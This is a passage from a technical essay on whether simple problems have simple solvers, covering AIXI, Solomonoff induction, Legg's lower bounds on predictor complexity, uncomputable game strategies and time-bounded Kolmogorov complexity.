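| Dogmatic prior, policy $\pi$, threshold $\varepsilon$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon) + O(1)$ | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

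Requiring short interpreters in both directions excludes the indifference prior for an agent with a long lifetime, but not a dogmatic prior that protects a simple policy. For "do nothing" and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $K(\pi)$ and $K(\varepsilon)$ are tiny, and the second column comes to seven bits. $K(U)$ is the length of an interpreter for $U$ on itself, which is a little over 200 bits for Tromp's language. So a machine perhaps a few hundred bits away from a natural one could keep AIXI idle for as long as idleness yielded a little reward. A predictor that used the same machine would make roughly a few hundred extra errors at most, and would then recover.

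Defenders of Solomonoff's theory answer the worry about the choice of machine by saying that different priors converge as data accumulate. They answer the worry that no computer can run the theory by pointing to computable approximations. Neth (2023) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these answers conflict even for prediction, because computable approximations do not always converge.

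### Are simpler hypotheses more likely to be true?

AIXI's prior assumes an answer to this question, but some writers have tried to justify Occam's razor using Solomonoff's theory itself. Solomonoff's predictors give higher probability to continuations that make the data more compressible, and Solomonoff proved in 1978 that their predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. These writers conclude that predictors that favour simplicity find the truth.

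Sterkenburg objects that this argument's conclusion only restates its assumptions. He relies on a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter about two ways to build a predictor. One is to run a universal machine on coin tosses, which seems to favour short programs. The other is to take every computable hypothesis (in a slightly weakened sense of "computable") and give each a positive weight by any rule that is computable in the same sense. Over all choices of machine and weights, the two methods produce the same set of predictors, and the second is defined without reference to simplicity.

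The proof of convergence doesn't need simplicity either. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $W$, the predictor's total expected error is at most $-\log_2 W$. With a starting weight of one in a thousand, the error is at most about ten bits, whether the hypothesis has a short program or a long one. If we reversed the weights of the first billion hypotheses, so that the most complex of them got the most weight, the predictor would still converge. According to Sterkenburg, the argument shows that a predictor that assumes a computable world does well if the world is computable.

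A weak preference for simplicity remains. Infinitely many positive weights can add up to 1 only if they shrink towards zero, so sufficiently long programs must get very little weight. But this gives no reason to prefer a ten-bit hypothesis to a twelve-bit one. Sterkenburg adds that the theory offers little guidance in practice, because for any computable prediction method one can choose a universal machine that makes the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's.

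Learning theory offers a different defence, based on counting. There are about two million programs of 20 bits or fewer. A hypothesis that is wrong 10% of the time has less than a one in a billion chance of fitting 200 random examples, so the chance that any bad hypothesis among the two million fits them all is about 0.15%. If a 20-bit hypothesis fits, we can be fairly confident in it. The calculation would work as well for any other two million hypotheses chosen in advance, however long, because it depends on the number of hypotheses rather than their length. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend algorithms of this type as a pragmatic base for practical methods and deny that they are a failed attempt to prove that simplicity leads to truth.

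The size of the solver doesn't depend on who is right here, because the bound for finite problems treats the prior as part of the problem description. An agent whose prior favoured complicated worlds might do very badly in our world, but it would still have a short optimal policy as long as the prior had a short, computable description.

### Weak hypotheses and short ones

In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues that a learner should choose the hypothesis that rules out the least while still fitting the examples, regardless of its length. For example, the hypothesis "All things are blue crabs" is short but rules out nearly everything.

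In Bennett's formalism, a hypothesis is a set of basic statements from a finite vocabulary. Its length is the number of basic statements in it, and its weakness is the number of complete statements that contain it. In one of his examples, two hypotheses fit the data. The first has one basic statement and is contained in two of the six possible complete statements. The second has two basic statements and is contained in four. A rule that minimises length picks the first, while Bennett's rule, which maximises weakness, picks the second.

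Bennett proves that, if all tasks are equally likely, choosing the weakest hypothesis maximises the probability of generalising from a small task to a larger one that contains it. Each additional possibility that a hypothesis allows doubles his count of the larger tasks it could fit. He also tested the rule on binary addition and multiplication, with four bits of input and four of output, for 16 cases in all. After 14 examples, the weakest hypothesis reproduced the full addition table in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. For multiplication, the figures were 46% and 21%. After only six examples of addition, they were 11% and 10%. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) calls the overall result a 110–500% improvement, but the rates were 1.1 to 5 times as high, which is an improvement of 10% to 400%. The factor of five comes from success rates of 5% and 1%.

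The proof relies heavily on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely, which anyone who accepts Solomonoff's prior will reject. It also seems to depend on how tasks are counted. Bennett defines a task as a set of situations and the correct decisions in them. For any given set of situations, a hypothesis fits exactly one set of correct decisions, however weak or strong it is. If tasks are counted this way, all hypotheses that fit the examples are equally likely to generalise, and only the experiments support preferring the weak ones. Those experiments cover two small arithmetic problems and measure length by counting basic statements, which is not the same as Kolmogorov complexity.

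Bennett accepts that simple hypotheses tend to generalise well in practice. He argues that this is because length depends on the vocabulary, and evolution and other goal-directed processes favour vocabularies that give short names to weak, widely useful constraints. With an unlimited vocabulary, every hypothesis could have a one-word name. This is the same problem as the rigged reference machine, where the choice of language also determines which programs are short.

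If Bennett is right, AIXI's prior is a poor guide to learning, but the best learner could still be a short program. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many hypotheses, so a few lines of code can list those that fit the examples, count what each one allows, and return the weakest, which is the one that allows the most. The program has to include the vocabulary, though, and a large, irregular vocabulary could take up most of its length.

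## Problems whose solvers must be complex even with unlimited time

The enumeration proof covers finite problems and requires a program that computes every candidate's exact score and halts. AIXI doesn't meet this requirement, and neither do some problems that look much simpler. Shane Legg proved that for one family of these problems, every computable solver must be long, even if the problem description is short and the solver has unlimited time.

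### Why AIXI's equation is not a short solver

The last sum in the AIXI equation adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs $q$ that would produce a given history. A computer can approximate this sum by running more and more programs for more and more steps, adding each program's weight once it has produced the history. But a program that hasn't produced the history after a billion steps might still do so later, or it might run forever without doing so. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine in every case whether another program will halt. So the computer always has a lower bound on the sum, but it cannot determine how far that bound is from the true value.

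An agent could act on its latest estimates. If going left is worth more than going right, the estimate for left will eventually be higher and stay higher, but if the two are worth exactly the same, their ranking may keep switching forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) identifies these ties as one of the main obstacles. Either action would do, but no general method can establish that two actions are tied. The planner for a known environment avoided this problem because it compared exact fractions.

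Leike and Hutter also prove that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. If some program computed AIXI's policy, someone could write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. The environment gives no reward while the agent does what the program would do, and full reward forever once the agent does anything else. It is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it a positive weight, say one in a million. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, so after enough cycles without reward, it expects less than a millionth of the maximum reward from continuing to act as the program would. But this environment is consistent with everything AIXI has observed, so its weight is still at least one in a million, and AIXI expects at least a millionth of the maximum from doing something else. AIXI would therefore depart from the program that computes its policy, which is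 a contradiction.

For any fixed lifetime $m$, AIXI's policy is a finite table that some program can print. But by the theorem, no single program prints the right table for every $m$. The proof of the earlier bound for known environments does not apply to AIXI, because no program computes the exact probabilities in AIXI's mixture.

### Is AIXI limit-computable?

Hutter wrote in 2012 that the actions in his one-line equation for AIXI are limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses can eventually settle on them. In 2015, he and Leike reported that AIXI is not limit-computable. The two statements partly concern different versions of AIXI.

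The one-line equation has a fixed last cycle, $m$. Other versions of AIXI run forever and give less weight to later rewards. Hutter's original definition of these versions counted only the rewards in futures where the environment never stops responding. Whether it never stops is hard to check because that involves infinitely many cycles. The definition also leads to odd choices. If one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then stops, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward, the agent chooses the second. Leike and Hutter propose counting every reward the agent receives, even if the environment later stops.

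| Agent | Exactly best action | Action within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never stops | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Not computable; these results leave open whether it is limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI with an endless life, original definition | Not limit-computable on some reference machines | Not limit-computable on some reference machines |
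| AIXI with an endless life, revised definition | Not computable; these results leave open whether it is limit-computable | Limit-computable |

Hutter's statement is therefore correct for a nearly optimal version of his equation. For the exact version, Leike and Hutter's upper bound is one level above limit-computable. Their lower bound shows only that, on certain machines, AIXI is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem, which is limit-computable. Every expected reward in the equation is limit-computable, but this doesn't guarantee that the best action is, because actions can tie. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses the revised definition throughout and lists the same two bounds for AIXI, although its abstract still describes AIXI as not limit-computable.

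An agent has to stop revising its guess at some point in order to act, which is an objection to counting the short program that produces the guesses as a short solver. Sterkenburg makes this objection about predictors. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which loses the guarantee of learning every computable sequence. Without a computable stopping rule, nobody could follow the method.

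### Every predictor fails on a sequence about as simple as itself

Sterkenburg traces this conflict to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce inductive reasoning to formal rules. Putnam wanted an inductive method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, and he showed that no method can do both.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, works out how complex a computable predictor must be if it only has to learn the simpler patterns. In the paper, a predictor is a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s and always halts with a guess about the next bit. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes in predicting the bits. There is no limit on the time, memory or data it can use, and nobody needs to know when it has made its last mistake.

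For any such predictor $p$, the following procedure generates a sequence that $p$ never gets right:

1. Run $p$ on the empty string and write down the opposite of its guess.
2. Run $p$ on everything written so far and write down the opposite of its guess.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

For example, suppose $p$ guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last bit will repeat. The procedure writes 1, so $p$ guesses 1 and the procedure writes 0, and so on. The result is 101010…, one of the easiest sequences to predict, yet $p$ gets every bit wrong. A programmer could add a rule that recognises alternating bits, but the same procedure would then produce another sequence that the improved predictor gets entirely wrong.

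The procedure consists of $p$ and a few lines of code that flip its guesses, so the opposite sequence $\omega$ satisfies

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of those few lines. For an infinite sequence, $K$ is the length of the shortest program that keeps printing it forever.

Using randomness does not help the predictor $p$. For each bit, the procedure can estimate how likely $p$ is to guess 0 or 1 and write the less likely value, so $p$ does no better than chance.

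Now suppose that $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It doesn't learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above $n$. But the sequence is at most $c$ bits more complex than $p$. Therefore

$$K(p) > n - c$$

This holds for every predictor that solves the problem. So unlike the finite problems, this one has no simple solution.

### What the extra bits encode

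Legg also shows that slightly more than $n$ bits are enough. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of up to $n$ bits. Some of them print bits forever, while others print a few bits and then halt or get stuck. Let $h$ be the number that print forever. Legg's predictor contains the number $h$ and works as follows when it has seen $k$ bits:

1. Run all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have each printed $k+1$ bits.
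2. Among these, look for programs whose first $k$ bits match the bits seen so far.
3. Take the first match in a fixed order and guess the bit that it printed next. If nothing matches, guess 0.

Without $h$, the predictor would face the halting problem. Suppose there were only ten programs and seven of them printed forever. When seven have printed their next bit, the other three might still be running. A predictor that waited for an eighth could wait forever, and one that stopped after six could miss the program that generates the sequence. If the predictor knows that seven programs print forever, it can stop waiting once seven have printed their next bit.

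Some programs print many bits before they get stuck, and these programs can mislead the predictor for a while. But there are only finitely many of them, so from some point on only the $h$ endless programs print enough bits. After that, the predictor needs only finitely many more bits to distinguish the true sequence from the others.

Writing down $h$ takes at most $n+1$ bits, plus about $2\log_2 n$ to mark where it ends. The rest of the predictor is the same for every $n$, apart from the few bits that specify $n$. So the simplest predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ has a complexity between $n$ and $n + O(\log n)$, to within a constant.

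So $h$ is almost incompressible, because a much shorter description of it would give a predictor shorter than the lower bound allows. The predictor also cannot work out $h$ from its data. Legg describes the extra complexity as "special information which cannot be learnt just through observing the sequence".

Legg concludes that powerful computable predictors cannot be elegant, but this depends on what counts as elegant. His own predictor consists of three short steps and one enormous number, which contains nearly all of its complexity. The program as a whole has no short description, although its design can be explained in a paragraph.

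### A million-bit example

Take $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. The problem is to learn every sequence that some program of up to a million bits prints.

Describing this problem takes 20 bits for the number 1,000,000, plus definitions of the reference machine, a predictor and learning. These definitions are the same for every $n$ and probably need no more than a few thousand bits. Every computable solver has a complexity of at least a million bits minus $c$, where $c$ is probably no more than a few hundred. Legg's predictor comes within about 40 bits of a million, not counting its fixed code. The shortest solver therefore takes up about 125 kilobytes, as much as a short book in plain text.

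The gap between the length of the problem description and the length of its solvers can be arbitrarily large. If $n$ is a trillion, the problem description grows by 20 bits, while every solver grows to about a trillion bits.

This refutes the suggestion from the LessWrong discussion that no simple problem has only complex solutions. The enumeration proof doesn't apply here because there are infinitely many candidates and no program can determine which of them qualify.

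Suppose a program could decide whether any given candidate learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. A short search program could then test candidates in order of length and print the first one that qualifies. The search program would need only $n$ and some fixed code, so for a large enough $n$ it would be far shorter than the predictor it printed. But a predictor's complexity cannot exceed the length of a program that prints it, so the deciding program cannot exist. The same reasoning rules out any program that takes $n$ and prints a qualifying predictor.

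Checking a predictor would mean confirming that it halts on every possible input and learns every sequence on the list, including sequences from programs that may or may not print forever. By contrast, a computer can check a proof of the four-colour theorem in a finite number of steps.

### One sequence at a time

Legg's lower bound applies to a single predictor that has to learn all the sequences, because any of them could be its input. For any one sequence, the enumeration proof's conclusion still holds. If a program $q$ prints the sequence, a predictor can count the bits it has seen, run $q$ until it has printed one bit more than that, and guess that last bit. This predictor is only a constant number of bits longer than $q$, so a simple sequence always has a simple predictor.

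A sequence can also be much more complex than the simplest predictor that learns it. A sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it.

Legg shows that some individual sequences can be predicted only by programs about as complex as the sequences themselves. He constructs such a sequence by tracking how every predictor shorter than $n$ bits has performed so far and making each new bit the opposite of what the most accurate one guesses. If one of these predictors made only finitely many mistakes, it would eventually become the most accurate and make another, so they all make infinitely many. The complexity of the sequence is between $n$ and $n + O(\log n)$, up to a constant. Such sequences take an extraordinarily long time to compute, which makes them poor models of anything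 an agent is likely to meet.

### If a solver could use a halting oracle

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. With one, a short predictor can learn every computable sequence, however complex. After seeing $k$ bits, it goes through all programs in order of length. It uses the oracle to check whether each program ever prints $k+1$ bits, runs those that do, and stops at the first one whose output matches the bits seen so far. It then predicts that program's next bit. Every wrong program eventually stops printing or prints a wrong bit, so the predictor ends up using a program that prints the true sequence.

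This predictor doesn't need $h$, because it can use the oracle's answers to find out which candidates to discard. Its length doesn't depend on $n$ either, so the argument that a simple problem has a simple solver works again.

The repair works only if the sequences come from ordinary programs. A program that can also consult the oracle can run the new predictor and print the opposite of each guess. Sterkenburg notes that the same argument applies if we add an oracle for machines that already have an oracle, and so on. At each level of this hierarchy, no predictor learns every sequence that machines of that level can generate.

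Solomonoff's theory widens the class of hypotheses in an attempt to avoid this problem. The wider class includes programs that may stop printing, so their probabilities can add up to less than 1, and it requires only that a program can approach each probability from below. This class contains a mixture of all its members. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio can go up or down as the approximations of both rise. Sterkenburg shows that Solomonoff's predictions therefore do not meet the weakened standard of computability that made the mixture possible. Defenders could call the theory the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions. Sterkenburg replies that it fails to meet one and goes further than the other requires, and that if both are real requirements, no universal prediction method exists.

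Legg considers giving predictors an oracle but rejects the idea because he wants a theory more realistic than Solomonoff's, and an oracle would make it less realistic.

### Nobody can prove that a powerful predictor works

Legg proves that, beyond a certain $n$, no proof could confirm that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, even if someone found one that does. The argument resembles Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

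Fix a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules by which a computer can check proofs. A short program can go through all possible proofs until it finds one whose conclusion has the form "$p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$", and then print $p$. The program contains the formal system, the number $n$ and some fixed code, so its length is a constant plus $O(\log n)$. If it ever printed a predictor, that predictor would have a complexity of at most this length. But a predictor that really learns all those sequences has a complexity of about $n$ or more. For large $n$ the two are incompatible, so the search never finds a proof, even though infinitely many statements of this form are true. (Legg requires only that the system be consistent. The argument also needs the system never to prove a false statement of this form, which is a slightly stronger condition.)

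Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems and reference machines, the limit is on the order of $n = 1{,}000$. He doesn't derive this figure, which depends mainly on how many bits it takes to write the axioms and the proof checker. If it is about right, nobody can prove that any predictor learns all the sequences that programs of more than about 125 bytes can print.

Legg infers that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem is narrower and concerns only proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to a high complexity. Researchers could still prove that a method learns some large and useful class of sequences. Someone who added the correct value of $h$ as an axiom could also prove that Legg's predictor works, but the formal system would then be about $n$ bits longer, and nobody could derive that axiom from the old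 ones.

### From predictors to agents

Legg extends both results to reinforcement learning, because an agent that chooses actions for their future rewards has to predict those rewards. His argument is brief, but a simple construction supplies the details. For each sequence, there is an environment that shows the agent one bit at a time and rewards it whenever its last action correctly predicted the next bit. An agent that eventually earns full reward in all such environments of complexity up to $n$ is a predictor for the corresponding sequences, so it needs about $n$ bits.

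AIXI's own standard is more forgiving. It averages over environments, so an agent loses very little by failing in those with tiny weights. For this standard there is a short solver that comes close to the optimum. Suppose that AIXI lives for $m$ cycles, that total reward is between 0 and 1, and that we are content with an expected reward within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's. Let $V$ be the reward that AIXI expects at the start of its life. The solver stores the largest multiple of $\varepsilon$ that is below $V$, and then does the following:

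1. Run more and more candidate environments for more and more steps.
2. After each round, find the best policy by counting only the environments that have responded so far.
3. When that policy's expected reward exceeds the stored number, print the policy and halt.

Environments that respond later can only add to the policy's expected reward, because rewards are never negative. The printed policy $\pi_\varepsilon$ is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI. The stored number is one of about $1/\varepsilon$ possible multiples, which gives

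$$K(\pi_\varepsilon) \le \log_2(1/\varepsilon) + K(\varepsilon) + K(m) + O(1)$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the stored number has only a thousand possible values, so it takes ten bits, but no general method can compute it. If the stored number is too high, the program may never halt, and if it is too low, the policy may be worse.

This policy is nearly optimal from the start of the interaction, a weaker condition than Leike and Hutter's requirement that an agent be nearly optimal after every possible history. It can also fail completely in an environment whose weight is well below $\varepsilon$. To guarantee good results in environments with weights as low as $2^{-n}$, we would have to make $\varepsilon$ smaller than $2^{-n}$, and the stored number would then take more than $n$ bits. This agrees with Legg's lower bound, by which an agent needs a long program to succeed in every environment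 up to a high complexity, even though a short program can do nearly as well as AIXI on average.

### Games with no computable winning strategy

In Legg's problems, a solver exists but has to be long. Some other problems with short descriptions have no computable solver at all. Michael Rabin gave an example in *Effective computability of winning strategies* (1957), a game that lasts only three moves. Suppes (1958) describes it in a review:

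1. Player I names a whole number $i$.
2. Player II, who has heard $i$, names a whole number $j$.
3. Player I, who has heard both, names a whole number $k$.

Player I wins if $g(k) = i + j$, and otherwise Player II wins. Both players know the function $g$, which is computable, so a program can always determine the winner.

For example, let $g$ list all the numbers that have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the number itself in binary. A computer can produce this list by running all programs in parallel and noting what they print. Player I wins by identifying where $i + j$ appears on the list. If $i + j$ isn't on the list, no program that short prints it, and Player II wins.

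Player II can always win, since infinitely many numbers are not on the list and one of them is larger than $i$. But no program can choose $j$ correctly for every $i$. If one did, adding its answers to $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ would produce infinitely many numbers with no short program. A short program could then print the first of these numbers with more than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Rabin's proof uses the same reasoning for every $g$ whose list is missing infinitely many numbers, provided that no program can print infinitely many of the missing ones.

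Suppes adds that if the players repeat the game and Player II always uses the same computable strategy, Player I can find a way to beat it after finitely many rounds.

Coin tosses help here, although they didn't help Legg's predictors. Player II can pick a random total that is longer than $i$ in binary and subtract $i$ from it. Very few numbers are compressible by more than 20 bits, so Player II would lose fewer than one game in 500,000. The program for this strategy is only a few lines long, but no program can provide a strategy that never loses.

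A halting oracle would also solve the game, since Player II could try one $j$ after another and ask whether $i + j$ ever appears on the list. Longer games can need stronger oracles. Blass (1972) showed that when players take turns naming numbers forever under computable rules, a winning strategy always exists somewhere in a hierarchy built from oracles for machines that already have oracles, continued beyond every finite stage. But for any level of that hierarchy, some game needs a strategy from a higher level, so no single oracle in the hierarchy is enough to restore the argument for all such games.

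### Opponents with no computable best reply

In Rabin's game, Player II needs a strategy that beats every possible opponent. John Nachbar and William Zame proved in 1996 that a similar problem can arise against one known opponent. They studied games that two players repeat forever, with later payoffs counting for less. In many of these games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategy has no computable best reply.

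In a simplified example, an opponent asks the player in round $n$ whether the $n$th program on a list of all programs will print "yes" or "no". The opponent runs the programs in the background and, when one prints an answer, rewards the player if the player's answer was the same. If a program never prints an answer, the player gets nothing for that question, whatever the player answered.

No computable reply can earn every available bonus. For any computable reply, the list includes a program that works out how the reply will answer the question about that program and then prints the opposite, so the reply misses that bonus. Later bonuses are worth less, but never nothing, so a best reply must earn them all and therefore can't be computable.

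A nearly optimal reply is much easier to find. The payoffs after some distant round add up to less than $\varepsilon$, so a planner can ignore them and work backwards from that round, as it did in the enumeration proof's finite problems. Leike and Hutter show that a nearly optimal policy is computable when the agent knows its environment, as it does here. The planner consists of the opponent's program, the rule for discounting payoffs, the number $\varepsilon$ and some fixed code. So although no program computes the best reply to this opponent, a program only slightly longer than the opponent's can compute a reply within a thousandth of the best.

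## What limits on computing time do to the argument

The planner that finds a nearly best reply to a known opponent is a short program, but it can take a very long time to run. If the player has two possible moves in each of 100 rounds, the planner has $2^{100}$ sequences of moves to compare, or about $10^{30}$. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the planner's length, not its running time. An agent with limited computing time needs a program that is both good and fast, and the shortest good program may be far too slow.

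### Adding a time limit

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it within $t$ steps:

$$K^t(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\}$$

The time limit $t$ is often a function of the string's length $n$, such as $n^3$. A longer limit never increases $K^t(x)$, because every program that finishes within the old limit also finishes within the new one. A program that contains $x$ and prints it is fast, so $K^t(x)$ is at most about $n$ for any reasonable limit. With unlimited time, $K^t(x)$ falls to $K(x)$.

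Unlike $K$, $K^t$ is computable. A computer can run every program of up to about $n$ bits for $t$ steps and find the shortest one that prints $x$, although this takes about $2^n \times t$ steps.

The choice of reference machine matters more for $K^t$ than for $K$. *Relativized depth* (2021) points out that changing the machine can alter $K^t$ by more than an additive constant, because an interpreter makes a program slower as well as longer. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) states a weaker guarantee for a suitably chosen machine. That machine's programs are at most a constant number of bits longer than those of any other machine, and their running time is at most polynomially greater. A program that takes a million steps on one machine might take a million squared on the other. So a claim about $K^t$ is fairly independent of the machine only if it still holds when $t$ changes polynomially.

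The enumeration proof now needs one more condition. If there are $M$ candidates and scoring each one takes $s$ steps, the search takes about $M \times s$ steps. For a best candidate $x^*$ and a program $D$ that describes the problem,

$$K^t(x^*) \le \ell(D) + O(1) \quad \text{if } t \text{ is at least about } M \times s$$

If the candidates are all the 100-bit strings and scoring each one takes a million steps, the proof gives a bound only if $t$ is at least about $10^{36}$.

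Even when enumerating every candidate is slow, another short solver may be fast. If the score is the number of 1s, a program can print $n$ 1s without scoring anything. The backward planner also finds a best policy without scoring every candidate. Showing that a time limit defeats the argument requires proving that no short program, known or unknown, is fast enough.

Limiting an agent's time per action usually makes more sense than limiting the time to print its whole policy. A perfect Connect Four player has an answer for 4.5 trillion positions, so printing its policy takes trillions of steps by any method. During a game, it needs only one answer at a time.

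### The shortest program for a given level of intelligence

In 2010, Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a formulation that includes both limits. Let $k(x, y)$ be the length of the shortest program that reaches an intelligence of at least $x$ on Legg and Hutter's scale when it has $y$ steps of computation:

$$k(x,y) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : \Upsilon(p) \ge x \text{ using at most } y \text{ steps}\}$$

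The function never falls as $x$ increases and never rises as $y$ increases. If $y$ is too small for any program to reach $x$, $k$ is infinite. Salamon suggested, with some caveats, that for any level $x$ a computable agent can reach, $k(x,y)$ becomes fairly small as $y$ grows without limit, and she wanted an actual number for "small".

The previous section's short solver, which comes within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's expected reward, supports Salamon's claim. Replies to her LessWrong question put a computable version of AIXI at about 300 lines. Another put a practical approximation at three megabytes, mostly because of its mathematical libraries. The approximation's developer said that it could exploit only very simple structure from reasonable amounts of data.

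The 300-line program would need more computation than any physical computer could supply, and the three-megabyte program runs on an ordinary computer but has a low $x$. Neither length gives the value of $k$ for a high $x$ and a feasible $y$, and that value is what people disagree about when they ask whether intelligence is simple.

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) note that general-purpose learning algorithms fit easily into 100 lines of Python if computing power is infinite. They count this as some evidence for simple principles of intelligence, but say it leaves open whether equally general algorithms can run on realistic hardware, and whether such algorithms would be simple.

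They look to animals for evidence about realistic hardware. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, they argue, adding more of the same brain tissue should not help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of a phone book produces the numbers in the second half. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. Human brains, however, are excellent at vision and navigation but struggle with long mental arithmetic, which suggests that specialized abilities evolve more easily than general ones.

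Salamon and her co-authors conclude that the evidence weakly favours simple principles, and they call it extremely preliminary. I put even less weight on brain size, at least as evidence about $k$. A larger brain can hold more learned information or more copies of a simple circuit, so the correlation fits either a long program or a short one.

### A string that no short program can print quickly

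There is a proof that $k$-like quantities can depend enormously on time. Let $x$ be the first $n$-bit string, in alphabetical order, that no program shorter than $n$ bits outputs within $t(n)$ steps. The argument has three parts:

1. Such a string exists, because there are fewer programs shorter than $n$ bits than there are $n$-bit strings.
2. By the definition of $x$, $K^t(x) \ge n$.
3. A short program prints $x$ if it has enough time. It runs every program shorter than $n$ bits for $t(n)$ steps, crosses off each $n$-bit string that one of them outputs, and prints the first string left. It contains only the number $n$, the rule for $t$ and some fixed code, so $K(x)$ is about $\log_2 n$ plus a constant.

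If $n = 1{,}000$ and $t(n) = n^3$, each program can run for a billion steps. There are about $10^{301}$ programs to run, so the search takes about $10^{310}$ steps. If every atom in the observable universe had performed $10^{20}$ steps a second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed fewer than $10^{120}$ steps.

The number 1,000 takes only about ten bits to write, but the fixed code includes a step-counting interpreter that could take several hundred bits or more. So for $n = 1{,}000$, the gap between $K$ and $K^t$ may be modest. For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, the description is only about ten bits longer, while any program that meets the time limit needs at least a million bits. The search would then take about $10^{301{,}048}$ steps.

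"Print this string" is therefore a simple problem with a unique solution. It has a short solver if time is unlimited, but every solver that meets the time limit is at least as long as the string, so none is much shorter than a program that stores the answer. The proof requires no unproved assumptions and works for every computable time limit, including $2^n$ and $2^{2^n}$.

Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, show that a constant fraction of all highly compressible strings of length $n$ are almost incompressible within the time limit. Their proof uses nearly the same search but prints the $(m+1)$th remaining string instead of the first, for varying $m$. The fraction is constant in that it doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, but the proof guarantees only $1/2^{c+1}$, where $c$ is the number of bits in the fixed part of the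 description. With $c = 500$, the guaranteed fraction would be far too small to notice.

They also discuss a 1968 theorem by J. Barzdins about a single infinite sequence that stays hard to compress under every computable time limit. The sequence is defined by a program that runs forever and occasionally prints a whole number. The $i$th bit is 1 if the program ever prints $i$, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows how many of the first $n$ numbers the program will print can wait until that many have appeared, then write down all $n$ bits. That count takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, and it plays the same role as $h$ in Legg's predictor. But the wait can be longer than any computable limit. Barzdins showed that for some program, under every computable limit, the first $n$ bits have a complexity of at least a fixed fraction of $n$.

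One could object that no environment with realistic computing power could reward an agent for giving the correct million-bit string. The environment would have to check the string, which takes about as long as finding it, because the check also requires running the other programs.

### Problems whose answers are easy to check

SHA-256 is a standard procedure that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, called a hash. Suppose the problem is to find an input whose hash begins with 80 zero bits. A computer can check a proposed answer in a few microseconds. But the only known way to find an answer is to try inputs until one works, which takes about $2^{80}$ trials on average, or $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. At a billion trials a second, this would take 38 million years.

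A program that makes these trials needs the code for SHA-256 and a loop, perhaps 10,000 bits. The first answer it finds will be about 80 bits long, so a program that stores the answer is both shorter and much faster. With only one answer to find, there is no trade-off between running time and program length, and the bound from the enumeration proof is too loose to be useful.

They do conflict if there are many puzzles. For each $i$ from one to a million, let puzzle $i$ be to find a number $j$ such that the hash of the pair $(i, j)$ begins with 80 zero bits.

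| Solver | Approximate length | Trials per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Searches from the beginning | 10,000 bits | $2^{80}$ |
| Stores the first 40 bits of each answer | 40 million bits | $2^{40}$ |
| Stores every answer | 80 million bits | None |

Each additional bit stored per answer halves the search. An agent limited to a billion steps per puzzle could not complete even the search in the middle row, so the best program known for it would be about ten megabytes long, even though the environment that sets the puzzles and checks the answers is short and fast. The machines that maintain Bitcoin solve similar puzzles at roughly $10^{21}$ trials a second. They could find one answer in about 20 minutes and the full list in just under 40 years.

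Nobody has proved that a shorter fast solver doesn't exist. The example assumes that SHA-256 has no exploitable shortcut, and the main reason to believe this is that decades of attempts to find one have failed. The general form of this assumption is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, even for a method that only has to succeed occasionally. Strictly, the general assumption doesn't apply to SHA-256, because it concerns how difficulty grows with the length of the input, and SHA-256 has a fixed output length.

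The best-known related question is whether P = NP, or roughly, whether a computer can quickly find an answer whenever it can quickly check one. Most researchers think that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, one-way functions don't exist, and the argument from simple problems to simple solvers still holds under a polynomial time limit for every problem whose answers can be checked quickly. A proof that some family of simple problems with quickly checkable answers can be solved fast only by long programs, however large the polynomial limit, would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. This is why the unconditional counterexample used answers that take so long to check.

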